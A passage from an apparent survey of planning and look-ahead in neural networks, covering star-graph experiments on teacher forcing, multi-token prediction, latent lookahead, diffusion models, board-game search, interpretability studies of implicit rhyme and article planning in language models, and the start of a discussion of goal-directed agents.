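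None of the three papers compares Leela with an otherwise equal network that lacks look-ahead. Cutting the special weight in L12H12 does not provide that comparison, because it damages a network that learned to rely on that weight. A network trained without look-ahead might have found another way to play just as well. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the DeepMind network from 2024 may also look ahead, since its design and strength are similar. A small version of that network struggled with Chess960, but if it does look ahead, it might have done even worse without that ability. A direct test would be to train two networks on the same games, prevent one from developing look-ahead, match their strength in ordinary chess, and then compare them under different starting positions or rules. Cruz proposes testing Leela's look-ahead under slightly different rules, but leaves that to future work.

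## Training sequence models to look ahead

Nobody designed the Leela network's training to produce look-ahead, but other researchers have tried to teach it deliberately, mostly to *sequence models*, which produce text, moves or routes as a series of tokens. These models are usually trained by next-token prediction, which can make look-ahead hard to learn, even in a puzzle that a person can solve in a few seconds.

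### Predicting one token at a time

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

This works for any distribution of answers, so producing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning. A model could work out the whole answer first and then write it down token by token.

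Critics of next-token prediction such as LeCun argue that small errors compound over a long answer, as they do in a long rollout. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) treats this as the lesser problem, because another program could check the output for errors and backtrack when it finds one.

They are more concerned about training. When a model writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens. During training, it instead receives the correct earlier tokens and predicts only the next one, a method called *teacher forcing*. This is efficient, but it shows the model part of the answer.

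### A star with five branches

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task to show why this matters. In a star graph, several branches lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. Here is an example with five branches:

- 7 → 31 → 52 → 18 → 64
- 7 → 12 → 80 → 45 → 9
- 7 → 93 → 26 → 71 → 38
- 7 → 5 → 67 → 40 → 88
- 7 → 59 → 14 → 33 → 76

The model receives the 20 links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (38). It has to write the path 7, 93, 26, 71, 38. Working backwards from the goal is easier than following all five branches outwards from the start. Only one link leads to 38, from 71. Only one leads to 71, from 26, and only one leads to 26, from 93. Three look-ups are therefore enough to find the right first step, 93.

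Teacher forcing makes most of this unnecessary:

| Correct tokens supplied | Token to predict | What the model needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93 | The branch that ends at 38 |
| 7, 93 | 26 | The link that starts at 93 |
| 7, 93, 26 | 71 | The link that starts at 26 |
| 7, 93, 26, 71 | 38 | The link that starts at 71 |

Only the first row requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut in the other rows the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later steps and has to learn the first step from that step alone.

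That is hard because training works by small improvements, and getting only some of the look-ups right doesn't improve the network's answer. Suppose the network could use any of ten operations for each of the three look-ups. Only one of the 1,000 combinations would find 93, and a combination with two correct look-ups would do no better than a guess.

The researchers trained a small transformer, the language model GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs each. With five branches, the networks found the right path in 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of new graphs. Picking a branch at random and following it to the end would succeed 20% of the time. With two branches, the networks scored between 48.5% and 49.8%.

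To confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the first step of a random branch. With five branches, the networks followed that branch correctly to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. GPT-2 large also failed when trained to predict only the first step, reaching 18.9% accuracy. So the first step is hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut removes the help that the later steps could have given.

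*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a wrong early token can lead to a series of further errors, because the model then has to continue from a mistake that did not appear in its training data. In the star graph, a model that starts down the wrong branch follows it correctly to the wrong endpoint.

### Removing the shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two changes to the training. In one, the networks wrote the path backwards, from 38 to 7, so that every step needed only one look-up. The other, "teacherless" training, replaced the correct earlier tokens with identical placeholders, so the networks had to work out the whole path from the graph. The table shows the results with five branches.

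| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Teacherless | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The networks succeed on the reversed version, which shows that they can carry out the look-ups. However, using reversal as a remedy requires someone to know in advance which order makes the problem easy.

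Teacherless training lets the network discover the order on its own. In the example, 71 is the easiest unknown token to predict because it is one look-up from the goal. Once the network can find 71, it can use it to find 26, and then 93. GPT-2 large did learn the later tokens first. To name 93, it had to compute the rest of the path internally before writing anything, which is a substantial form of look-ahead.

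But the method is fragile. Mamba scored zero on every graph shape tested, and the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest shape, which had two branches and paths of five nodes. GPT-2 large scored zero on graphs with 20 branches and on graphs with two branches and paths of 20 nodes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, but still counts it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

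In each experiment, the training and test graphs had the same number of branches of the same length. The successes were therefore on new graphs of a familiar shape, which also makes the failures more striking. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models might struggle to plan plot twists in stories for similar reasons, but they did not test this.

Later work showed that transformers can learn the task through next-token prediction after all. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used, and had them predict the description of the graph as well as the path. These networks solved over 95% of new graphs in most of the shapes tested, while networks that trained on as many examples but predicted only the path failed.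 It is unclear why predicting the description helps so much. Some shapes were still too hard after 50 million examples, so ordinary training remains inefficient for teaching this kind of look-ahead.

### Predicting several tokens at once

A milder change keeps the correct earlier tokens but asks for more than the next one. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a language model several output heads on top of one shared network. At each position t, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the one after it, and so on up to n:

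loss = −Σₜ [log P₁(xₜ₊₁) + log P₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + log Pₙ(xₜ₊ₙ)]

Each probability depends only on the tokens up to position t. In the five-branch example, four heads would have to predict 93, 26, 71 and 38 right after the model wrote 7. The third head could find 71 with a single look-up from the goal, which might give the shared network a starting point for finding the rest. At later positions, the model could still identify the branch from the correct earlier tokens.

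A 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, both programming benchmarks. The benefit grew with model size. These benchmarks measure many skills at once, so the gains don't show how much the models looked ahead or whether they would handle longer problems than those they trained on.

The extra heads can also make text generation up to three times faster. But in the standard design, the model doesn't use their predictions to revise its choice of the next token, so any look-ahead that improves that choice has to happen inside the shared network.

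### Thinking ahead in latent states

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called *latent lookahead*. The network works on predictions of the coming tokens before it chooses the next one, and uses those predictions to make the choice.

A 4-by-4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4, shows why looking ahead could help. Suppose the top row is blank, 2, blank, 4. The first blank could be 1 or 3. If the second blank's column already contains a 1, the second blank must be 3, which leaves 1 for the first. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the second blank before it can fill in the first.

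With latent lookahead, the network proceeds as follows:

1. It processes the puzzle and produces a latent state, from which it would normally choose the next token.
2. It feeds this state back in as an extra input, without turning it into a token, and produces another state. It repeats this τ times.
3. It processes all τ states together. Each can draw on the others, so what the network works out about later tokens can change its prediction of the next one.
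4. It chooses the next token from the first of the revised states.

Training makes the j-th latent state predict the token j places ahead:

loss = ordinary next-token loss − Σⱼ log P(xᵢ₊ⱼ | earlier tokens and all τ latent states)

A latent state can represent several possibilities at once. For the first blank, it might initially give 1 and 3 equal probability, then favour 1 once the later state predicts 3. The network would lose that uncertainty if it had to write a token immediately. Noci and colleagues tracked the first latent state in a 4-by-4 puzzle and found that its prediction became more definite over successive steps.

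They trained small two-layer transformers from scratch on four tasks, including Sudoku, mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, and ProsQA, where the model has to decide which of two points can be reached in a network of links. For comparison, they gave one version the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens, which provide extra room for computation without requiring the model to predict the future.

| Task | Next-token prediction | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
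|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9-by-9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Latent lookahead's gain over next-token prediction is large on full-size Sudoku, though the model still failed almost two-thirds of the puzzles. The gain on mazes is negligible, since latent lookahead solved only six more of the 200 test mazes.

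Extra computation explains only part of the improvement. A version that repeated the latent steps but predicted only the last token also beat the ordinary model. But an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80.0% of the small Sudokus, while the two-layer network with 15 latent passes solved 89% using about as much computation. Multi-token prediction also helped on Sudoku, but it stopped improving as the researchers increased the number of predicted tokens, whereas latent lookahead continued to improve.

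The network must perform its latent steps one after another, which slows training. It also predicts one answer instead of comparing the consequences of different choices, so the process is closer to a single rollout than to tree search.

All four tests used new puzzles of the same kind and size as the training puzzles. The method helped much less with models already trained on large amounts of text. Noci and colleagues added it to OLMo 2, a language model with one billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 38.0% without the method, 39.0% with four latent steps and 37.9% with six. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5, improved by at most 0.7 percentage points on the same problems and not at all on Sudoku. The researchers suggest that such models may already have learned to look ahead, and other studies of ordinary language models offer some evidence for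 this. Another possible explanation is that the skill is hard to add late in training.

### Filling in the answer in any order

The reversed star graph was easy because each step had only one answer. *Discrete diffusion models* can take advantage of this without anyone reversing the path. In training, researchers replace random tokens with a mask symbol, and the network learns to restore them from the tokens on both sides. To write an answer, the network starts with a mask in every position and fills in the tokens it is most confident about first, one or more at a time.

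In the five-branch example, a diffusion model can copy the start and the goal into place, then fill in 71, then 26, and finally 93. Each step needs only one look-up. A next-token model has to output 93 first, so it must do all three look-ups before it writes any of these numbers.

Trainin and colleagues compared the two approaches using almost the same 12-layer transformer for both. The next-token version could use only earlier tokens, while the diffusion version could use the whole sequence. Both learned the star graph, but the next-token model needed far more examples, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. The diffusion model filled in its paths backwards from the goal.

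Three variations of the task confirmed that the order makes the difference. In one, both models wrote the path backwards, in another they predicted only the first step, and in the third they received the first step as a hint. In each case, the two models needed similar numbers of examples. The diffusion model therefore had no general advantage in learning, and did better on the original task because it could avoid the hard step.

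The next-token model learned the original task in two jumps. The first came at about the same point in training as the diffusion model's only jump, and the researchers interpret both as the models learning to follow single links. The next-token model then made little progress for a long time before it learned to trace a whole branch. Its internal states also carried much more information than the diffusion model's about each node's distance from the centre. Oddly, the next-token model learned to look ahead even though it was slower to learn the task, and Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model had not really learned to do so.

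That conclusion depends on what counts as looking ahead. Working back from a goal is an established planning method, and the Sokoban network builds part of its paths this way. But the diffusion model never has to choose between branches, so its success is weak evidence that it could compare possible futures if a task required it.

The model's accuracy also depends heavily on filling in only a few nodes at a time. In graphs with two branches and paths of 20 nodes, it placed 99.96% of nodes correctly when it filled in one at a time, 99.6% with two, 75.6% with four, and 35.6% with eight. Practical diffusion models often write long answers in blocks, which also limits the shortcut. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node path into two blocks, the model had to fill in the first block forwards because the end of the path wasn't available yet.

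To test whether the model could do more than work backwards, the researchers built graphs with branches at both the start and the goal, and supplied a point in the middle of the path. A diffusion model trained on these graphs filled in the path outwards from the middle. It found this easy order only after training on the new structure. The researchers trained a separate model for each shape and size of graph, so they did not test whether a model could handle larger graphs than it had trained on. They also say it is unclear whether diffusion would keep its advantage in problems with no easy place to start.

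They also compared full-size language models. Diffusion models generally did better on Sudoku and on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On planning trips between cities, one diffusion model was competitive, while another did much worse, partly because its answers were in the wrong format. The models differed in size and training, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of diffusion itself.

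### Search around a model and search within its output

Researchers can give a model an explicit search rather than rely on it to learn to look ahead inside its activations. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried this in two ways with one model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. In *external search*, a separate program runs the search and queries the model about each position. In *internal search*, the model writes out the search itself.

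The model is a transformer with 2.7 billion weights, trained on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. It reads and writes positions as text. Given a position and a move, it can write the next position, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. It therefore serves as a world model, a value function and a policy. Like DeepMind's earlier chess network, it learned its chess evaluations from Stockfish, so playing chess without search is a form of amortised planning.

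External search works much like MuZero's, but with priors calculated from the model's estimates of each move:

P(a) = 0.95 × (share among the five best moves) + 0.05 / (number of legal moves)

A move outside the top five gets no probability from the first part. In a position with 30 legal moves, its prior is 0.17%, so the search will rarely examine it.

| Search in chess | Rating | Average time per search |
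|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Search added 286 points in all, but each search took 12 minutes. The ratings are on a scale for fast games, and the searching versions were too slow to play those games within the time limit. The ratings also can't be compared directly with those in DeepMind's earlier tournament, because the network that scored 2299 there rates 2926 on this scale.

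For internal search, Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model further on a mixture of 40% trees and 60% ordinary game data. When it plays, the model estimates the value of each move. It then writes the positions that follow the most promising moves, evaluates the opponent's replies, and revises its estimates, all in one continuous output.

Suppose the model first gives three moves winning chances of 60%, 55% and 50%. It then looks at the opponent's best reply to each move and lowers the estimates to 30%, 52% and 45%, so it plays the second move instead of the first. In one real position, the model corrected itself this way and found the only winning move after looking one step further along its top three lines.

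The model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when it had room for a larger tree. But even the largest trees in the playing tests covered four moves at each of two levels, or only 20 positions beyond the current one (4 + 16). External search can examine thousands of positions because the separate program keeps track of them and the model evaluates only one at a time. Internal search needs no such program and only one call to the model, but the whole tree has to fit in the model's text. The researchers stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, so the two methods' ratings aren't strictly comparable.

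Both methods were tested mostly on new positions. Only 10% of the positions in the model's test games were in its training data, and almost none of those between moves 20 and 50 were. External search with 2,000 simulations also helped about as much in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, but the model had already trained on 1.2 billion Chess960 positions. Even without search, it played Chess960 better than DeepMind's earlier network, and Schultz and colleagues suggest that this training may be the reason.

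They also tested the model on randomly generated boards, many of which could never occur in a real game. It chose a legal move 99.6% of the time and wrote the next position correctly just as often. Its knowledge of how pieces move therefore transferred very well, but these tests did not measure whether the moves were good.

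## Whether language models plan ahead without being trained to

Noci and colleagues suggested that latent lookahead did little for existing language models because those models may already have learned to look ahead. A model can often write a good sentence without looking ahead, by choosing one plausible word after another, but sometimes the right word depends on a later one. A writer who is going to say "accountant" has to put "an" before it, and a poet who means to end a line with "rabbit" has to choose earlier words that lead to it. Researchers have used both situations to test whether models trained on ordinary text look ahead.

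### Written plans and unwritten plans

A model can plan in writing, as the chess model of Schultz and colleagues did when it wrote out a search tree, or as many models now do when they reason step by step before answering. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this explicit planning in *What's the plan?*. The experiments in this section all concern implicit planning, in which the plan exists only in the network's activations.

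A model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. Maar and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that a fixed amount of computation per token cannot produce principled reasoning, but reply that shaping a line of verse takes much less than principled reasoning. An implicit plan can also remain available after the pass that created it, because later passes can use earlier activations through attention. A model could choose a rhyme at the end of one line and use that choice while it writes the next.

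Implicit plans can also shape the reasoning a model writes. In studies that Maar and colleagues cite, researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The models must have had the answer in some form before they wrote the reasoning.

### A strict test

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for implicit planning. The first, *forward planning*, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes the model to produce it. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that later word or idea.

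For example, when a sentence begins "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the second condition, that the representation also shapes the words leading up to "Austin", probably isn't met, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

This test requires strong causal evidence, but a model can pass it without comparing possible futures the way MuZero does. Passing shows that the network has learned to look ahead and that a goal shapes the steps it takes towards it, but doesn't show whether the network searches.

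A probe cannot establish either condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its later tokens even though counting needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case, in which they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four animals it would be. On Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7.

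The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually still produced the original one. The earlier words in the sentences also did little to narrow down the animal. One sentence described a fox as "small" and "curious", which would suit many animals. The patching result doesn't rule out a plan stored at several positions, but it shows that a successful probe is weak evidence of planning.

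### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for implicit planning. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a large set of *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each stands for a single recognisable idea. Researchers can turn a feature up or down and see how the text changes.

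In one test, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The simile disappeared too, so the features had affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by injecting a feature for that word.

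*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) relays the finding that, across 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the line 70% of the time. The same change had no effect at other positions in the text. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

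The 70% figure measures forward planning, because it counts a success whenever the word appears. The evidence that the rest of the line adapts comes from individual examples, which Maar and colleagues find persuasive but few. Outside researchers also can't repeat the experiment, since Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the simplest tasks that would require backward planning and gave them to openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In each task, a small word has to agree with a later one.

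| Choice | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is" (an accountant) | The 14-billion model found over 80% of the "an" cases, and the two smallest models found none |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" (is 1) | Models with at least 8 billion weights were always right |
| "el" or "la" | A Spanish description of an octopus (el pulpo) | No model found more than 60% of the "la" cases |

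In the first task, 353 of the 458 items need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The other 105 items are therefore the better test of whether a model plans ahead.

In the model with 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" became active before the model wrote the article, and these activated features for "an". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features for the later word by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with four and eight billion weights. Boosting random features did not help. The changes hardly affected the items that needed "a", probably because a model can get those right by producing "a" by default.

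The "accountant" feature favours "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted it while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit that happens to take several tokens, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the choice of verb depends on a subtraction. The small models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they did not use the answer to choose the verb.

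### Planning a line of verse

Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a rhyme, but it began most second lines with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features marking an approaching line ending made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for a couplet's rhyme sound with features from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they deleted the last word from both the rewritten second line and the original, and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily there than in the original line, but it did about equally well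 with both.

The larger models sometimes prepared for a rhyme a few words in advance. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features partway through children's stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the corresponding word, such as "had a recurring dream". The larger models did this more often.

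Maar and colleagues found planning more widely, in 23 open models with between one and 32 billion weights. Their method needs no transcoder. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they average the model's activations at the end of many lines with each ending, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations at one position:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

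In one couplet, a house built of "sturdy, reddish brick" stood for years, "enduring every trick". When the model was steered toward a new rhyme, the house endured "sun and rain" instead. In most models, steered couplets used the new rhyme about as often as unsteered couplets rhymed.

The test for backward planning removed the first line, the steering and the last word of the second line, then had the models fill in the missing word. For example, "rain" is a natural ending for "enduring sun and", even for a reader who doesn't know that the line has to rhyme. The models chose words with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often in steered lines as in ordinary ones, so the steering had also changed the earlier words to suit the rhyme.

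These results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model filled in the gap, which may have hidden a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues also traced the mechanism in one model, Gemma 2 9B, and found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the first line into the second. These heads usually affect word choice only towards the end of the line. Both studies therefore suggest that models prepare over a phrase more than over a whole line.

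All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Steering there may be much like giving the model a different word to rhyme with. If so, the model could look back at that word when needed, without having stored a plan. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break, where the features appeared in Claude.

### Improvised rhymes and planned code

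Smaller models can rhyme without planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that encoded a later word. Suppressing that feature early also had to change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. They found no such feature. The features for "habit" mattered only at the final word, so the researchers call the rhyme improvised.

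The researchers then applied the same test to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They labelled 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not clearly label the other 36. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from 0, so the second item has index 1, and the solution needs a 1 near the end of the instruction. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma that leads to the sorting rule. The 1 never appeared, and the program failed its tests.

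The model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. On one problem, it had features for two competing formulas and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the feature for the wrong formula's minus sign led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

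Some of the features labeled as planning may not be planning. In one problem, Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the number 2 to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the task description. The network has done very little computation by that layer, so this could be a loose association between words. They also found features that passed both tests even though only one of the ten tokens each promoted most was related to the later text.

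### Six methods that failed

Jacopin tried to change rhymes in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He first applied six standard methods to Gemma, including steering vectors and activation patching, but none made the target rhyme the model's top prediction. The same kind of steering did change a factual answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", with a probability of 39.3% for "Berlin". He concluded that these methods can't detect rhyme planning and that, of the methods he tested, only transcoder features can.

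Maar and colleagues succeeded with simple steering, so Jacopin's failure isn't general. He gives two likely reasons for it. He counted only cases where the target became the top prediction, so he would have missed large increases that fell short of that, and he added the new rhyme without suppressing the old one.

In one experiment, a researcher used transcoder features to try to change the missing last word of a poem, which would naturally rhyme with "about". He suppressed the features for that sound and injected one for "around". When he did this at any position except the last, the probability of "around" stayed at about one in 20 million. At the last position, just before the missing word, it rose to 45.7%. This was one of the better results among 136 combinations. The effect was largest at that position in 70% of them, but the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only nine and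 stayed below one in a million in 98.

Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the Claude finding. He corrected the claim in a July 2026 revision because changing the features at the line break has no effect in these models. The prompt also supplied every word of the last line except the rhyme, so a plan could not have influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The experiment therefore can't test backward planning, and its results are compatible with the improvisation that Nainani and colleagues found in a closely related model.

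The "early commitment" he describes concerns layers, not words. He argues that the network settles on an answer partway through its layers and that no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. When he injected a contradictory feature into Gemma's last three layers at up to twice the original strength, the answer didn't change. In Leela, by contrast, the late layers often overturned a correct move. He also found that rhyme words persisted to the output in Gemma, which has 26 layers, but faded in Llama, which has 16. He suggests that commitment needs more than 16 layers, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't enough to show that depth is the cause.

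### What activations reveal about the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (*Parascopes*, 2025) tested how much of the next paragraph they could recover from a model's activations at a paragraph break. They define planning only by whether this information can be recovered, so their results can't satisfy the strict test but do indicate how far ahead the information extends.

In one method, researchers copied Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break into a second run of the model that had no other context, and let it write. In another, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and a separate network turned that summary into text. They then measured how similar the text from each method was to the paragraph the model had originally written.

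| What the method had to work with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank context | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank context | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Activations and a trained map | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens. They revealed the subject much better than the details. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations at its start, they got little beyond the subject.

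They also tested when the information appears, using Gemma 2 9B and pairs of paragraphs on set topics. Text recovered just before the break between paragraphs had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. At the break, the similarity rose to 0.48. The model apparently did not represent the next topic until it was about to write about it.

### Useful now, or prepared for later?

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the features that help a model choose its present word may also happen to predict later ones. Pochinkov and colleagues note that earlier researchers called this the "breadcrumbs" explanation, as opposed to "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now because it will be useful later. For example, a model about to write a paragraph on Mayan architecture needs the topic to choose the first word, and the topic also makes some of the later words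 predictable. Neither the paragraph experiments nor a probe can rule out the breadcrumbs explanation.

To rule it out, researchers have to change the representation of the later word and check whether the earlier words change to suit it. The article and verb tasks are the cleanest tests, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word. Maar and colleagues' rhyme steering tests a short phrase, and because the first line stays the same, its subject can't explain why the words before the rhyme change. The rabbit couplet experiment tests most of a line, but only in a few examples from one model. The programming cases use the same kind of test, although it is less certain what their features represent.

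### Separate skills or a general ability

The look-ahead in these models does not seem to come from one general planning mechanism. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prepares for English nouns but does much worse with Spanish ones, even though the tasks have almost the same format. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme forward contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan for one kind of task at a time, depending on its size and how common and important the task is in training. If so, finding a plan in one task is weak evidence that the model will plan in an unfamiliar one.

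Larger models planned more, though the studies disagree about how large a model must be to plan. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in a model with one billion weights. The largest open model they tested has 32 billion, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so the results may understate what current models do.

How a model is trained may matter as well as its size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the teacher forcing used in next-token training weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen it because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

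## Whether planning makes a system better at pursuing goals

A system pursues a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles. A delivery robot pursues the goal of getting to room 12 if it can get there from either the lobby or the roof, and takes the stairs when the lift is broken. A wind-up toy that happens to roll into room 12 isn't pursuing that goal, because a slight turn at the start would make it miss.

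Some systems do this without planning. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from a cold or a warm start, even with a window open, just by comparing the current temperature with the setting. To find out what planning adds, it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Can the system plan?
- Does it plan towards a stable goal, one that stays the same across situations?
- Is that goal the one its designers intended?

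A system can plan without pursuing a lasting or intended goal. A language model that picks a rhyme before it writes the line can plan a little, but the rhyme matters only for that line. A chess program with a sign error in its scoring might plan skilfully to lose every game.

### The case for planners, step by step

A planner can keep its knowledge of the world separate from its goal. Supporters of planning infer that a planner can take on a new goal, find new ways to reach it, and recover when something interferes. These abilities are advantages only where a reactive policy lacks them.

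A system can easily take on a new goal if someone supplies it in a usable form. Sobal and colleagues' latent planner did this, and so did HILP, a learned policy, although HILP performed worse. Planning doesn't guarantee success if the system has to discover the goal itself. MuZero, which plans, failed at most of the new robot-arm tasks before it had practised them.

Planners seem more likely than reactive policies to find new ways to reach a goal. If the bridge the robot has always crossed is closed, a planner whose model includes a tunnel can find that route, while a reactive policy needs training that covered such closures. Results from Chess960 give some support, since the network trained to copy Stockfish did less well against opponents that searched than it did in standard chess. But Groshev and colleagues' policy solved new Sokoban levels without searching, so the advantage depends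 on how much the new situation differs from those in training.

Recovery from interference depends mostly on how often the system checks its current state. If someone pushes a robot sideways, a reactive policy acts from the new position, while a planner that keeps following its old plan goes wrong. Sobal and colleagues' planner did much worse when it replanned rarely. Planning helps with recovery mainly when the interference leaves the system in a state its policy never learned to handle.

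Reactive policies take little compute to run. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that they can also exploit recurring patterns and ignore whatever doesn't affect their reward. They may then lack details that a new goal depends on, and the same is true of MuZero's value-equivalent model.

### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what a system must know if it is good at many goals. Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent always knows the current state, can get from any state to any other, receives a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy.

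A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ = 0 means perfect play. Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

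|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is its estimate. If P is 0.5 and a perfect agent handles goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. With an agent that has a tenth of the best possible success rate, the estimate is equally accurate at depth 1,001.

An observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent bets about the world. Suppose a robot's step across a slippery square succeeds 70% of the time, and the observer doesn't know this. The robot can win by pressing a blue button and then succeeding *at most* k times in ten attempts, or by pressing a red button and then succeeding *more than* k times. It returns to the square between attempts. The button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

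| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
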